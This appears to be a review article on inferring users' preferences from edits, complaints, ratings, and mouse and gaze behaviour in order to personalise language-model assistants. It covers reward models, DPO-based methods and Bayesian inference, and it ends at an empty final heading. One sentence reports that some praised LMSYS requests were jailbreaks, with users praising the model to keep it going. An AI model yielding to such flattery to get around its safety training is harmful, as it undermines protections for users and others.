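# Inferring user preferences from behaviour with prompting, retrieval and preference models

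## What does it mean to extract a preference from behaviour?

Extracting a preference from behaviour means turning a user's actions into a record of what they want, in a form that changes how the system handles the next request. Users who send an AI assistant the same request may want quite different answers, but few spell out their preferences. They edit the draft, rephrase the request, pick one answer over another, or stop reading halfway. The wider aim is personalisation, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines as aligning a model's output with the preferences of a single individual, in content as well as style.

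Suppose a manager asks an assistant every Friday to summarise a project report. The assistant returns three paragraphs. She cuts more than half of the text, breaks the rest into bullet points and sends it to her team. The following Friday she does it again. She never rates the summaries or mentions bullet points to the assistant. A colleague who watched her do this would soon learn that she wants a short, bulleted summary, but software has to infer it from a log of drafts and edits.

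### Feedback and preference

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a stated wish. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a judgement can be inferred, such as an edit, a rephrased request or time spent reading. The difference is the user's purpose, so the same gesture can be either kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgements, gives two commercial examples. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which is better, which is explicit feedback. The image generator Midjourney returns several pictures per request, and the company trains on the user's selection. This feedback is implicit because users select a picture mostly because they want it.

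Explicit feedback is the better evidence where it exists. But Xu, Chen and colleagues point out in their February 2026 survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, that it is sparse, so developers fall back on implicit feedback. The manager has given no explicit feedback, but provides new implicit feedback every week.

In this literature, "preference" can mean either a choice between two responses or what a person wants in general. A preference pair consists of two responses to one request, with a record of which the user preferred. The manager's edit yields a pair with almost no extra work if the system treats her version as the winner and the assistant's draft as the loser. A pair records the user's choice but not the reason for it. A preference description states what a person wants in ordinary language, such as "short bullet points". It can cover requests for which nobody has compared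 responses, but a person or program had to guess it. Pairs are also weaker evidence than they look because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often just the better of the alternatives shown, and both can be bad.

Systems can be divided in the same way. Xu and colleagues distinguish response-based methods, which represent a user through evaluations of candidate responses, from persona-based methods, which use fairly stable traits and wishes. The kind of persona most relevant here is a short text summary of a user's preferences that a language model writes and the system includes in its later input.

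The survey also classifies preferences along two axes. The first, taken from earlier work, runs from explicit to implicit. The second divides preferences by subject matter into behavioural and topical. Behavioural preferences (tone, format, style of argument) govern how the assistant should communicate and reason. Topical preferences (fields of interest, opinions, likes and dislikes) govern what it should prioritise. The manager's case covers all four combinations if she states one behavioural and one topical preference explicitly.

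| | Behavioural (how to communicate) | Topical (what to prioritise) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | She writes "bullet points, please" | She writes "I only need budget and deadlines" |
| Implicit | She turns paragraphs into bullet points every week | She always keeps the budget lines and deletes the staffing news |

The label "behavioural" is a little confusing, because it describes what the preference is about, not whether the evidence for it came from behaviour. Xu and colleagues regard behavioural preferences as often stable across tasks and topical ones as more dependent on context. If that is right, a system can carry "bullet points" over from reports to emails with less risk than "leave out staffing". But the classification doesn't help identify a preference in the first place. When the manager deletes a paragraph about staffing, she both shortens the text and drops a subject, so that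 edit alone doesn't show whether she wanted a shorter text, no mention of staffing, or both.

### From an edit to a new summary

Every system of this kind observes behaviour, infers a preference, stores the result and uses it on a new request. For the manager, the system might log each draft with her final version, infer that she wants short bullet points, save that phrase under her account, and add it to the instructions when she requests next Friday's report. The saved result is the system's preference representation, which may be text, selected past examples or numbers.

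Xu and colleagues write D for the data collected about a user and p(D) for the estimate of that user's preferences that the system computes from it. The system's next action depends on both this estimate and the task. The steps form a loop because the new summary leads to new behaviour. If the manager forwards the bullet points unedited, the guess was probably right, though she may also have been in a hurry.

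It helps to separate the steps in extracting a preference, because a fault in each needs a different repair. A system might produce a bad summary because it logged the wrong thing, drew the wrong conclusion, kept an outdated note or applied a good note to the wrong task, and the user can't tell which from the summary. In 1998, *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* by Oard and Kim already treated observation, inference and prediction as distinct stages whose order can vary. A system might estimate from reading time what rating a user would have given an article, then predict ratings for new articles. Or it might predict how long the user would spend on a new article, then infer how much the user would value it.

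Xu and colleagues name three techniques for using implicit preferences: in-context prompting, retrieval-augmented generation and preference modelling. Ziems and colleagues group personalisation methods in nearly the same way. The techniques differ in what they store and when they infer preferences.

In-context prompting relies on a language model's ability to adapt to examples or descriptions in its input, the prompt, without any change to its parameters (the internal numbers set by training). A model used this way is called a frozen model. The system could keep the manager's last five drafts, each with her edited version, and put them before the new report in the prompt. The model would then infer what she wants while writing the new summary, leaving no statement of her preferences that anyone could inspect. Alternatively, a language model could read the five pairs before the request arrives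 and write a persona, such as "wants under a hundred words, in bullet points", which the system stores and the manager could read. Either way, the examples or persona must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

A year of edits may not fit in the prompt, and most of them will be irrelevant to the current request. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the user's history in a store outside the model, searches it for relevant items when a request comes in, and adds those items to the prompt. The search commonly uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. For next Friday's report, the search should find the manager's edits of earlier reports and not her holiday plans. The store mostly holds evidence without conclusions, so the model has to infer the preference from the retrieved items each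 time, which makes the search the weak point. Ziems and colleagues observe that keyword-based retrievers may match words but miss what the user needs, and that a new user has little history to retrieve.

Preference modelling infers preferences during training. A reward model is trained to score responses by how much people would prefer them, and a personalised reward model's scores depend on which user is asking. The system stores the inferred preferences as numbers, either the parameters of a whole model or a short list of coefficients for each user on top of a shared model. When the report arrives, the assistant can generate several summaries and return the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the scores earlier, to train the assistant itself. According to Ziems and colleagues, training-based personalisation needs substantial data from each user, risks fitting that user's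 accidental habits, and takes far more computation than the alternatives.

Few systems rely on prompting, retrieval or preference modelling alone. Any system that retrieves past examples also puts them in a prompt. *PLUS*, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues review, learns to write text summaries of users and feeds them to a reward model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a single model that infers a new person's scoring function from a few of that person's choices, supplied as examples in its input. This combines the scoring used in preference modelling with prompting's ability to adapt at inference time.

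### Turning choices into scores

A reward model has to produce scores, yet its training data contain only choices. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Suppose a reward model scores the bullet-point summary one point above the paragraphs. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the predicted chance that the manager would choose the bullet points is about 73%. If the scores were equal, it would be 50%.

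The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability at 0.73, so a single score, such as 4.2, doesn't show whether an answer is good. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and recommends testing it on comparisons held back from training and checking its calibration and its effect on later behaviour.

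Training infers the scores from recorded choices. For each recorded pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the manager chooses the bullet points and 1.31 if she chooses the paragraphs. The program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty, which widens the gap between two options' scores when one is consistently chosen over the other.

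The formula allows for inconsistent choices, but it assumes they become vanishingly rare as the gap between scores widens. Real raters make mistakes even on easy comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues (2017) corrected for this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* by assuming a constant chance of error. Because each response gets a single score, the formula also cannot represent someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert lists such failures of transitivity among the ways measured preferences depart from theory, but still considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

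### Origins

Economists were inferring preferences from behaviour long before software did. They call the result revealed preferences, a notion for which Ziems and colleagues cite Paul Samuelson's 1948 work. The methods described here descend more directly from recommender systems and web search. Oard and Kim noted that users rate few things because rating takes effort. They proposed inferring something like a rating from what users already did, such as examining an item, keeping it, or referring to it in a reply or quotation. In 2002, Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* treated clicks as comparisons between links. Users seldom click far down a list, however relevant the link, so a click makes a poor absolute rating. But someone who reads from the top and clicks link 3 after skipping link 2 probably prefers 3 to 2. Joachims trained a ranking function on such comparisons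 from 260 queries by about 20 people, mostly researchers and students in one artificial-intelligence group, then mixed its results with Google's in a single unlabelled list. Users clicked more of the learned function's links on 29 of 88 queries and more of Google's on 13; the rest brought a tie or no clicks. The trial was small, and its users had similar interests, which made the task easier. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims also drew preference judgements from sequences of reworded searches, an early form of the rephrased request to a chatbot.

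Reward models for today's assistants grew out of a different line of work with the same kind of data. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated agent, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers, Christiano among them, applied the method to text summaries in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. The standard method pools everyone's choices into one reward model. This supplies far more data than any individual could and does no harm where people agree, for instance in preferring a correct answer to a wrong one, but it averages their preferences where they differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another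 who prefers a casual one. The shared model scores the two answers about equally and serves neither user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for individual models because of disagreements like this one. An individual model needs only a small change to the formula, since r(A) becomes the score of A for a particular user, but it has to rely much more on that user's own data. The manager's model would have to learn mostly from the manager's weekly edits, which other people's taste for flowing prose would have cancelled out in the pool.

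## Which user behaviours carry information about preferences?

Modelling one user's preferences requires data from that user, but most users deliberately provide very little and seldom rate answers. They correct the assistant or rephrase a request far more often, and they scroll whenever they read a long answer. These behaviours are harder to interpret than ratings, and researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from them.

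### How rarely people rate answers

Researchers cite a figure that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) takes it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025), which takes it from a May 2024 blog post on the website of Nebuly. The figure is a vendor's estimate, and Nebuly benefits if ratings look scarce because it sells analysis of how people use chatbots. The blurb for a Nebuly talk, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2025), puts the share at less than 1%.

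Companies' own logs are better evidence, though each company counts something different. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a "love" reaction, a heart that the user adds by holding a finger on the message. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers a sample of 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They sent roughly 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only about 200 times, a rate of 0.6%, with ratings in 2% of conversations. That is about one rating for every two developers, far too little to model anyone individually.

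People who rate responses may not be typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, of which 75.7% were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. It warns that the raters chose to give feedback and that their conversations may differ from ordinary traffic. Meta's heart reactions are concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add one to end a conversation warmly.

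Such ratings are still useful when pooled over many people. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts, and its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta saw when it tested those versions on users. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearted answers on a new user's first day was also associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But with one heart per thousand messages, a system can learn almost nothing about a single user's preferences.

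### What software can record instead

| Signal | What the software records | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The draft and the user's version | What to change in length, format, wording or content |
| Correction | A follow-up such as "no, I wanted…" | The fault, and often the remedy |
| Rephrased request | Both wordings and the answers to them | The first answer missed the point |
| Frustration | The tone of the follow-up | Something went wrong, but seldom what |
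| Copying | The text the user selected | That part was worth keeping, or worth quoting in a complaint |
| Mouse movement | Cursor position over time | How far and how long the user read |
| Gaze | The estimated point on the screen | Which passages the user looked at |

Edits carry the most detail, since each contains a rejected and an accepted version, and methods such as CIPHER turn them into descriptions of preferences. But an assistant sees only the edits that users make inside the same product. If a manager pastes a summary into an email and trims it there, the log records nothing after the paste. Public chat logs contain only messages, so they don't show how often users edit or copy responses. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models on clicks and copies. They also asked participants to copy out a sentence after each task, to test whether people look longer at sentences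 they consider important, but did not analyse the answers.

Messages are easier to count. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in what users typed after an answer. One of them read the first 300 conversations with more than one user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. Of these, 77 contained feedback, 101 instances in all:

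- 37 repeated or rephrased requests
- 24 requests for clarification
- 18 complaints that included a correction
- 13 complaints without one
- 9 expressions of praise or thanks

The claim that about 30% of conversations contain feedback comes from this count. Its base is narrower than it sounds, because only a third of the million conversations have a second user message.

A typed "that's wrong" is explicit feedback because the user means it as a judgement, while a rephrased question is implicit. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues call both explicit, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) call both implicit.

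Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations to find out when users give feedback. They drew 34 of the conversations at random from WildChat, a log of chats that people shared in exchange for free use of a GPT service. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. In the LMSYS conversations, it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and 24 of 25 from the fifth onward, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in these conversations. Nearly all the feedback was negative. This makes sense because a user who is still typing at the fifth message usually wants something the assistant hasn't yet provided.

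The definition is also broad. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback, though it might simply be the user's next step. Software also has trouble telling feedback from other requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompted the open model Mixtral to find feedback automatically, and only 58 of the 134 passages it marked were correct. GPT-4o-mini, using a better prompt by Liu and colleagues, still missed almost two thirds of the feedback in their fully labelled conversations. Both models are old now, but the training experiments on such data included their mistakes.

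Praise is rare and can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests were jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and users were praising the model to encourage it to continue.

Frustration gives a coarser signal. Nam and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the sentiment of each developer message that followed an answer. They first used a separate prompt to remove pasted error logs, which the model tended to misclassify as anger. The model labelled about 7% of all the developers' messages negative and 1% positive, together more than 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the model on 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. They probably sampled by the model's labels. If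 so, a quarter of the messages labelled neutral did carry some sentiment, and the 8% total is an underestimate.

Sentiment only weakly predicted whether a developer would keep using the tool (correlation of 0.15). It also tracks what the developer thinks of an answer, and even a correct answer can annoy them. "This doesn't work, fix it now" is a clear sign of failure, but a system would have to use other parts of the conversation to learn what the developer wanted.

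### Training on complaints

In an early attempt to learn from typed feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on answers that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had not been trained as chat assistants, so almost any set of decent answers might have helped.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that the user complained. For each setting, they took 20,000 conversations in which their classifier had detected negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the original request. GPT-4o-mini was given only that request in one version, and was also given the first answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

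They tested the models on two benchmarks, using GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. MTBench has 80 fairly short two-part questions that people wrote for the benchmark. WildBench has 1,024 longer and harder requests from real users, and the tests used 500 of them. Each cell below gives the score after training on answers based only on the request, then the score after training on answers that also took the complaint into account.

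| Conversations | Model | MTBench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on MTBench in three of four cases and worsened them on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Data aimed at past failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the training may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts on WildBench because users there already state what they want.

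They tested neither explanation directly, but one of their other results fits the second. They had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS. It scored the complaint-informed answer higher in 48% of cases when given the user's follow-up message, but in only 19% when given the original request alone. An answer written to satisfy one user's complaint looks worse as a general answer to the original request.

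*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) argued that users' complaints are useful and that LLM judges fail to recognise their value. The researchers began with 500 hard requests, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic, and good answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, each with one error: it swapped cause and effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. It also wrote the complaint that a user might make. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty answer with and without the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the error was gone. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

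Both models fixed more errors when they saw the complaint. On the planted errors, the rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from under half to about four fifths for Qwen3-8B. On the real complaints, it rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. When told only that the answer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% of the planted errors.

But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions of the planted errors side by side, it preferred the one written without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the one written with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error. So the researchers isolated the cases in which only the complaint-informed revision had fixed the fault:

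| Revisions by | Judge chose the fixed answer: planted errors | Judge chose the fixed answer: real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

They attribute this to models judging poorly on problems they also solve poorly. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with the complaint.

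The result for planted errors is convincing, since human checkers mostly agreed with the program about which errors were gone (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real complaints the kappa was only 0.24. The test on real complaints is also somewhat circular, because a model that has read a complaint will do better at addressing it. The researchers only revised answers, whereas Liu and colleagues trained models. A systematic error by the judge could have distorted the WildBench scores, particularly if the error grows with difficulty, but the same judge scored MTBench, where the complaints helped.

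Before using the real complaints in their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash remove any that would not apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, a user might request a pasta recipe and later say that it should be vegan. This left 47.9% of the complaints. The removed complaints are exactly the kind that are useful for personalising a model, though they are no use for correcting a shared one. Liu and colleagues trained on both kinds together, which risks teaching a model to apply one user's preferences to everyone.

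### Dissatisfaction as a training signal

DRIFT (Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training) makes much less use of the complaint's content. (A separate method called Drift personalises a model's output while it generates text.) Wang and colleagues started from WildFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 had labelled 88,920 WildChat conversations. About 12% showed a dissatisfied user and 5% a satisfied one, so a method that needs praised answers has less than half as much data as one that uses complaints.

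DRIFT builds each preference pair from an answer that disappointed a real user, which it labels as rejected, and a fresh answer from the model being trained, which it labels as preferred. It then trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The updated model writes the preferred answers for the next round. A fresh answer is not guaranteed to be better, but the method assumes that it usually is, because a real user was dissatisfied with the old one.

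After two rounds of training on the full dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14B version's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. SPIN, a rival method that always treats the satisfying answers as the preferred ones, lowered the 7B model's score to 37.9 after two rounds on a smaller sample.

It is less clear that the gain comes from users' dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4's scores, not users' reactions, determine the losing answers. The 14B model scored slightly higher with this data, at 59.3. In the main experiment, they gave the model the user's complaint when it wrote the new answer, but withholding the complaint made only a small difference. Much of the gain must come from the way DRIFT builds its pairs. The resulting model, like those Liu and colleagues trained, is the same for every user.

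### Mouse and gaze

A user who reads an answer and leaves without typing gives none of these signals. Chang and colleagues built the IFLLM dataset, released in June 2026, to test whether reading behaviour alone shows which answer a person prefers. It covers 1,336 tasks completed by 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

In each task, the worker picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, chosen to be familiar but not well known. The worker then spent at least 90 seconds asking a chatbot at least three questions about it. In 695 of the tasks, two models answered side by side, and the worker had to say which answer was better before asking the next question. In the other tasks, the worker saw one answer at a time.

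The workers used their own computers, and a program called WebGazer estimated from webcam images where on the screen they were looking. It needed calibration at the start of each session, and the researchers required an accuracy of at least 70%. The website logged the gaze and mouse positions, and the character of text under each, about ten times a second. It did not store video.

The researchers computed features from these logs, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest character reached. They gave these features, along with the lengths of the question and answers, to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many small decision trees. They tested it against reward models that read only the text, using comparisons held back from training. The text was nearly useless for predicting the workers' choices here, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only 53% of the time when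 asked to do so. All the answers came from capable models and the workers didn't know the topics well, so few mistakes were obvious to them.

The researchers used each set of predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the average gain in score over the same models before this training.

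| Source of preferences | Accuracy | Gain in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | +0.12 |
| Gaze and lengths | 60.9% | +0.11 |
| Mouse and lengths | 62.7% | +0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and lengths | 64.2% | +0.19 |
| The workers' actual choices | – | +0.11 |

The rise to 64% and the near-tripling of the training gain come from different models, although the paper's summary reports them in one sentence. The most accurate predictor, at 64%, used both signals, while the near-tripling came from the model without gaze. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the combined model's +0.19 is not clearly better than the gain from text alone.

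The usefulness of gaze and mouse data depends on the length of the answer. A short answer fits in its box, so the mouse can rest anywhere while the person reads, and the random forest relied more on gaze. People have to scroll through a longer answer, which brings the mouse to the text and makes it follow their eyes closely. The training gain from mouse data also grew with length, from about 0.2 points on short answers to 0.4 on long ones. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam gaze estimates harmed the combined model's training on longer answers.

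The 64% accuracy may be optimistic because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7%. Oddly, predicted choices trained better models than the workers' real choices. The researchers attribute this to the confidence weights on the predictions, which let training focus on the clearest cases. The real choices had no such weights and were used with a different version of DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of mouse data. A small check with human raters, on 30 questions and one of the eight models, did favour the combined predictor over text alone.

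The sample is small, and its members were paid to read. Before the researchers excluded people for poor data, 27 workers had done 80% of the tasks. All of them knew they would have to choose between the answers, so they had a reason to read both. Someone skimming an answer at work may behave quite differently. The recording also raises privacy problems, and users may object to it.

IFLLM also falls short of modelling an individual. Identifying the five most active workers to the random forest did not improve its predictions, so the forest mostly learned how people in general read an answer they like. IFLLM cannot score an answer that nobody has read, because it needs the reading behaviour as input. It could supply preference pairs to train a personalised reward model for a user who never rates anything, but at 64% accuracy more than one pair in three would have the wrong winner.

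## Why does behaviour not settle what a user prefers?

Even a perfect record of what a user did would not settle what the user wanted. A system observes only actions, so to infer preferences it has to assume how preferences lead to actions. If that assumption is wrong, more data can make the system more confident in a wrong answer.

### Behaviour as a noisy choice

Write H for a hypothesis about what the user wants and B for the behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the hypothesis once the system has seen the behaviour:

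P(H | B) = P(B | H) × P(H) / P(B).

P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis was before the behaviour was observed. P(B | H), the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if the hypothesis were true. P(B) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the results, called posteriors, add up to 1.

The likelihood has to come from a model of how people choose. The usual one assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

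P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. Here r(c) is how much the person values the result of option c, and β is how reliably they pick the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Raising β to 3 lifts the chance of choosing an option that is better by one point from 73% to 95%. But a careful person with a one-point preference (β = 3) behaves exactly like a careless person with a three-point preference (β = 1), so choices alone don't show how much someone cares.

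Jeon and colleagues' main idea is that this formula covers far more than explicit comparisons. To apply it, a developer must specify which options the person had and what each would have led to. Their examples involve robots, but most have a close counterpart in a chat assistant:

| With a robot | With an assistant | Options the person chose from |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two movements | Picking the better of two answers | The two on show |
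| Improving the robot's movement | Editing a draft | The original and the improved version |
| Switching the robot off | Stopping an answer halfway | Stopping it or doing nothing |
| Giving an instruction | Typing "no jargon" | Every instruction they might have given |

A system often has to guess which options the user was choosing between. If it assumes that a user who edits a draft chose between the draft and the final version, it learns only that the user prefers the final version. If it assumes that the user chose among all possible versions, it concludes that the final version is the best one, which is false if the user stopped editing once the text was good enough. Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set of options can make the inference worse. With a wrong model of the person, a robot may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

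### Short, bullets or both?

Suppose the manager turns a 200-word paragraph into a 60-word bullet list. The system compares three hypotheses: she wants only short text, only bullets, or both. Before the edit, it assigns "both" half the probability of each of the others. A person who wanted only short text would probably have cut words and kept the paragraph format, so the system gives the edit a likelihood of 0.2 under "short". It gives the edit 0.3 under "bullets" and 0.6 under "both".

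Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.08 for "short" and 0.12 for each of the others. Dividing by the total, 0.32, gives the posteriors in the fourth column below. The system then answers the next request in bullets, and she shortens that answer too. A person who only wanted bullets would have little reason to shorten it.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of first edit | After first edit | Likelihood of second edit | After second edit |
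|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Bullets | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

The second edit almost rules out "bullets", which had been tied for most likely. It barely separates "short" from "both", because the answer already had bullets and she would have shortened it under either preference. To tell these two apart, the assistant would have to send a short paragraph and see whether she breaks it into bullets.

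A user's reaction to a response does not show which feature caused it. Working that out is called preference attribution. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, count it among the main difficulties of learning from preference pairs, since a choice may reflect either the content of an answer or its presentation. Attribution is harder with little data, and they often have only 5 to 15 pairs per user. Their method has a language model propose explanations and keeps those that help predict choices held back for checking. This will remove many wrong explanations, but it cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together. If every short answer a user has seen was also bulleted, "short" and "bullets" predict the held-back choices equally well.

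*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states this limit as a proposition. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record of behaviour, but the user prefers a different action in each. A method that uses only the record must give the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Recording the same kind of behaviour for longer doesn't help. A reliable statement from the user can help, as can an experiment such as the short paragraph, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

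The posteriors also depend heavily on likelihoods that somebody had to choose. If the first edit had a likelihood of 0.4 under "short" instead of 0.2, the same two edits would give 59% for "short" and 37% for "both", reversing the system's conclusion. The system also can't infer a hypothesis that isn't on its list. Even if the manager cuts her summaries because her team reads them on their phones, the system will still divide all the probability among its three hypotheses.

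### Behaviour with other causes

Some behaviour has little to do with the user's preferences. The best-documented example is the effect of a search result's position on clicks. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked the first far more. To test whether the first result was simply better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and had judges rate how relevant each result looked. In 36 cases under the swap, the judges considered the second result more relevant. Students clicked only the first in 10 of these and only the second in 7. They seem to have trusted Google's ranking over their own judgment of the results.

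The researchers also tested the rule from Joachims's 2002 paper that someone who skips one link and clicks a lower one prefers the lower one. It agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, close to the 89.5% rate at which the judges agreed with each other. The rule works fairly well because such a user has gone against the bias. The rule that a clicked link beats the unclicked one just below it is much less reliable. Users had looked at the lower link only about half the time, and someone who blindly clicked the top result on every search would have made this rule look 62.4% accurate. These figures measure relevance as other people judged it, so they don't show how well clicks reveal one person's taste.

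The same bias could affect which answer users choose when a chat assistant shows two side by side, but the developers can randomise the order and measure the effect. They have less control over other causes.

Factual corrections are easy to mistake for preferences. If the manager changes a deadline from 12 May to 19 May, the edit is about equally probable whether she likes bullets or prose, so it should leave the posteriors unchanged. But a system that turns every edit into a preference pair would learn from this one too. If she deleted a sentence because the date in it was wrong, the system might infer that she likes shorter summaries or doesn't care about deadlines.

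A user's lack of reaction is also weak evidence of what they prefer. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, doing nothing is one of the options, so a person who leaves a robot running has given some evidence of their preference. How much it reveals depends on how often people act when something is wrong. Suppose the manager edits 30% of the summaries she dislikes and 5% of those she likes. If she was equally likely to like or dislike a summary, leaving it unedited raises the probability that she liked it from 50% to about 58%. Suppose instead that she gives a thumbs-down to 2% of the answers she dislikes and never to one she likes. The absence of a thumbs-down then raises the probability that she liked an answer from 50% to only 50.5%. Both calculations assume that she read what the system wrote.

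A shared account causes a different error. If the manager's deputy uses her login and turns bullets back into prose, a system that assumes one user per account will treat both people's edits as one person's changing preferences. It may average the two tastes, or lower its estimate of β and learn less from every later edit. Allowing for two users could correct the error, but a log labelled only by account doesn't show who made each edit.

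A person's choices can look erratic even when she makes no mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a rational person who values two things but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. If she has to choose between options she can't rank, her choices look noisy to an observer. Modellers commonly treat such reversals as errors, and *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) criticises them for doing so without examining the person's perspective.

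### Engagement without value

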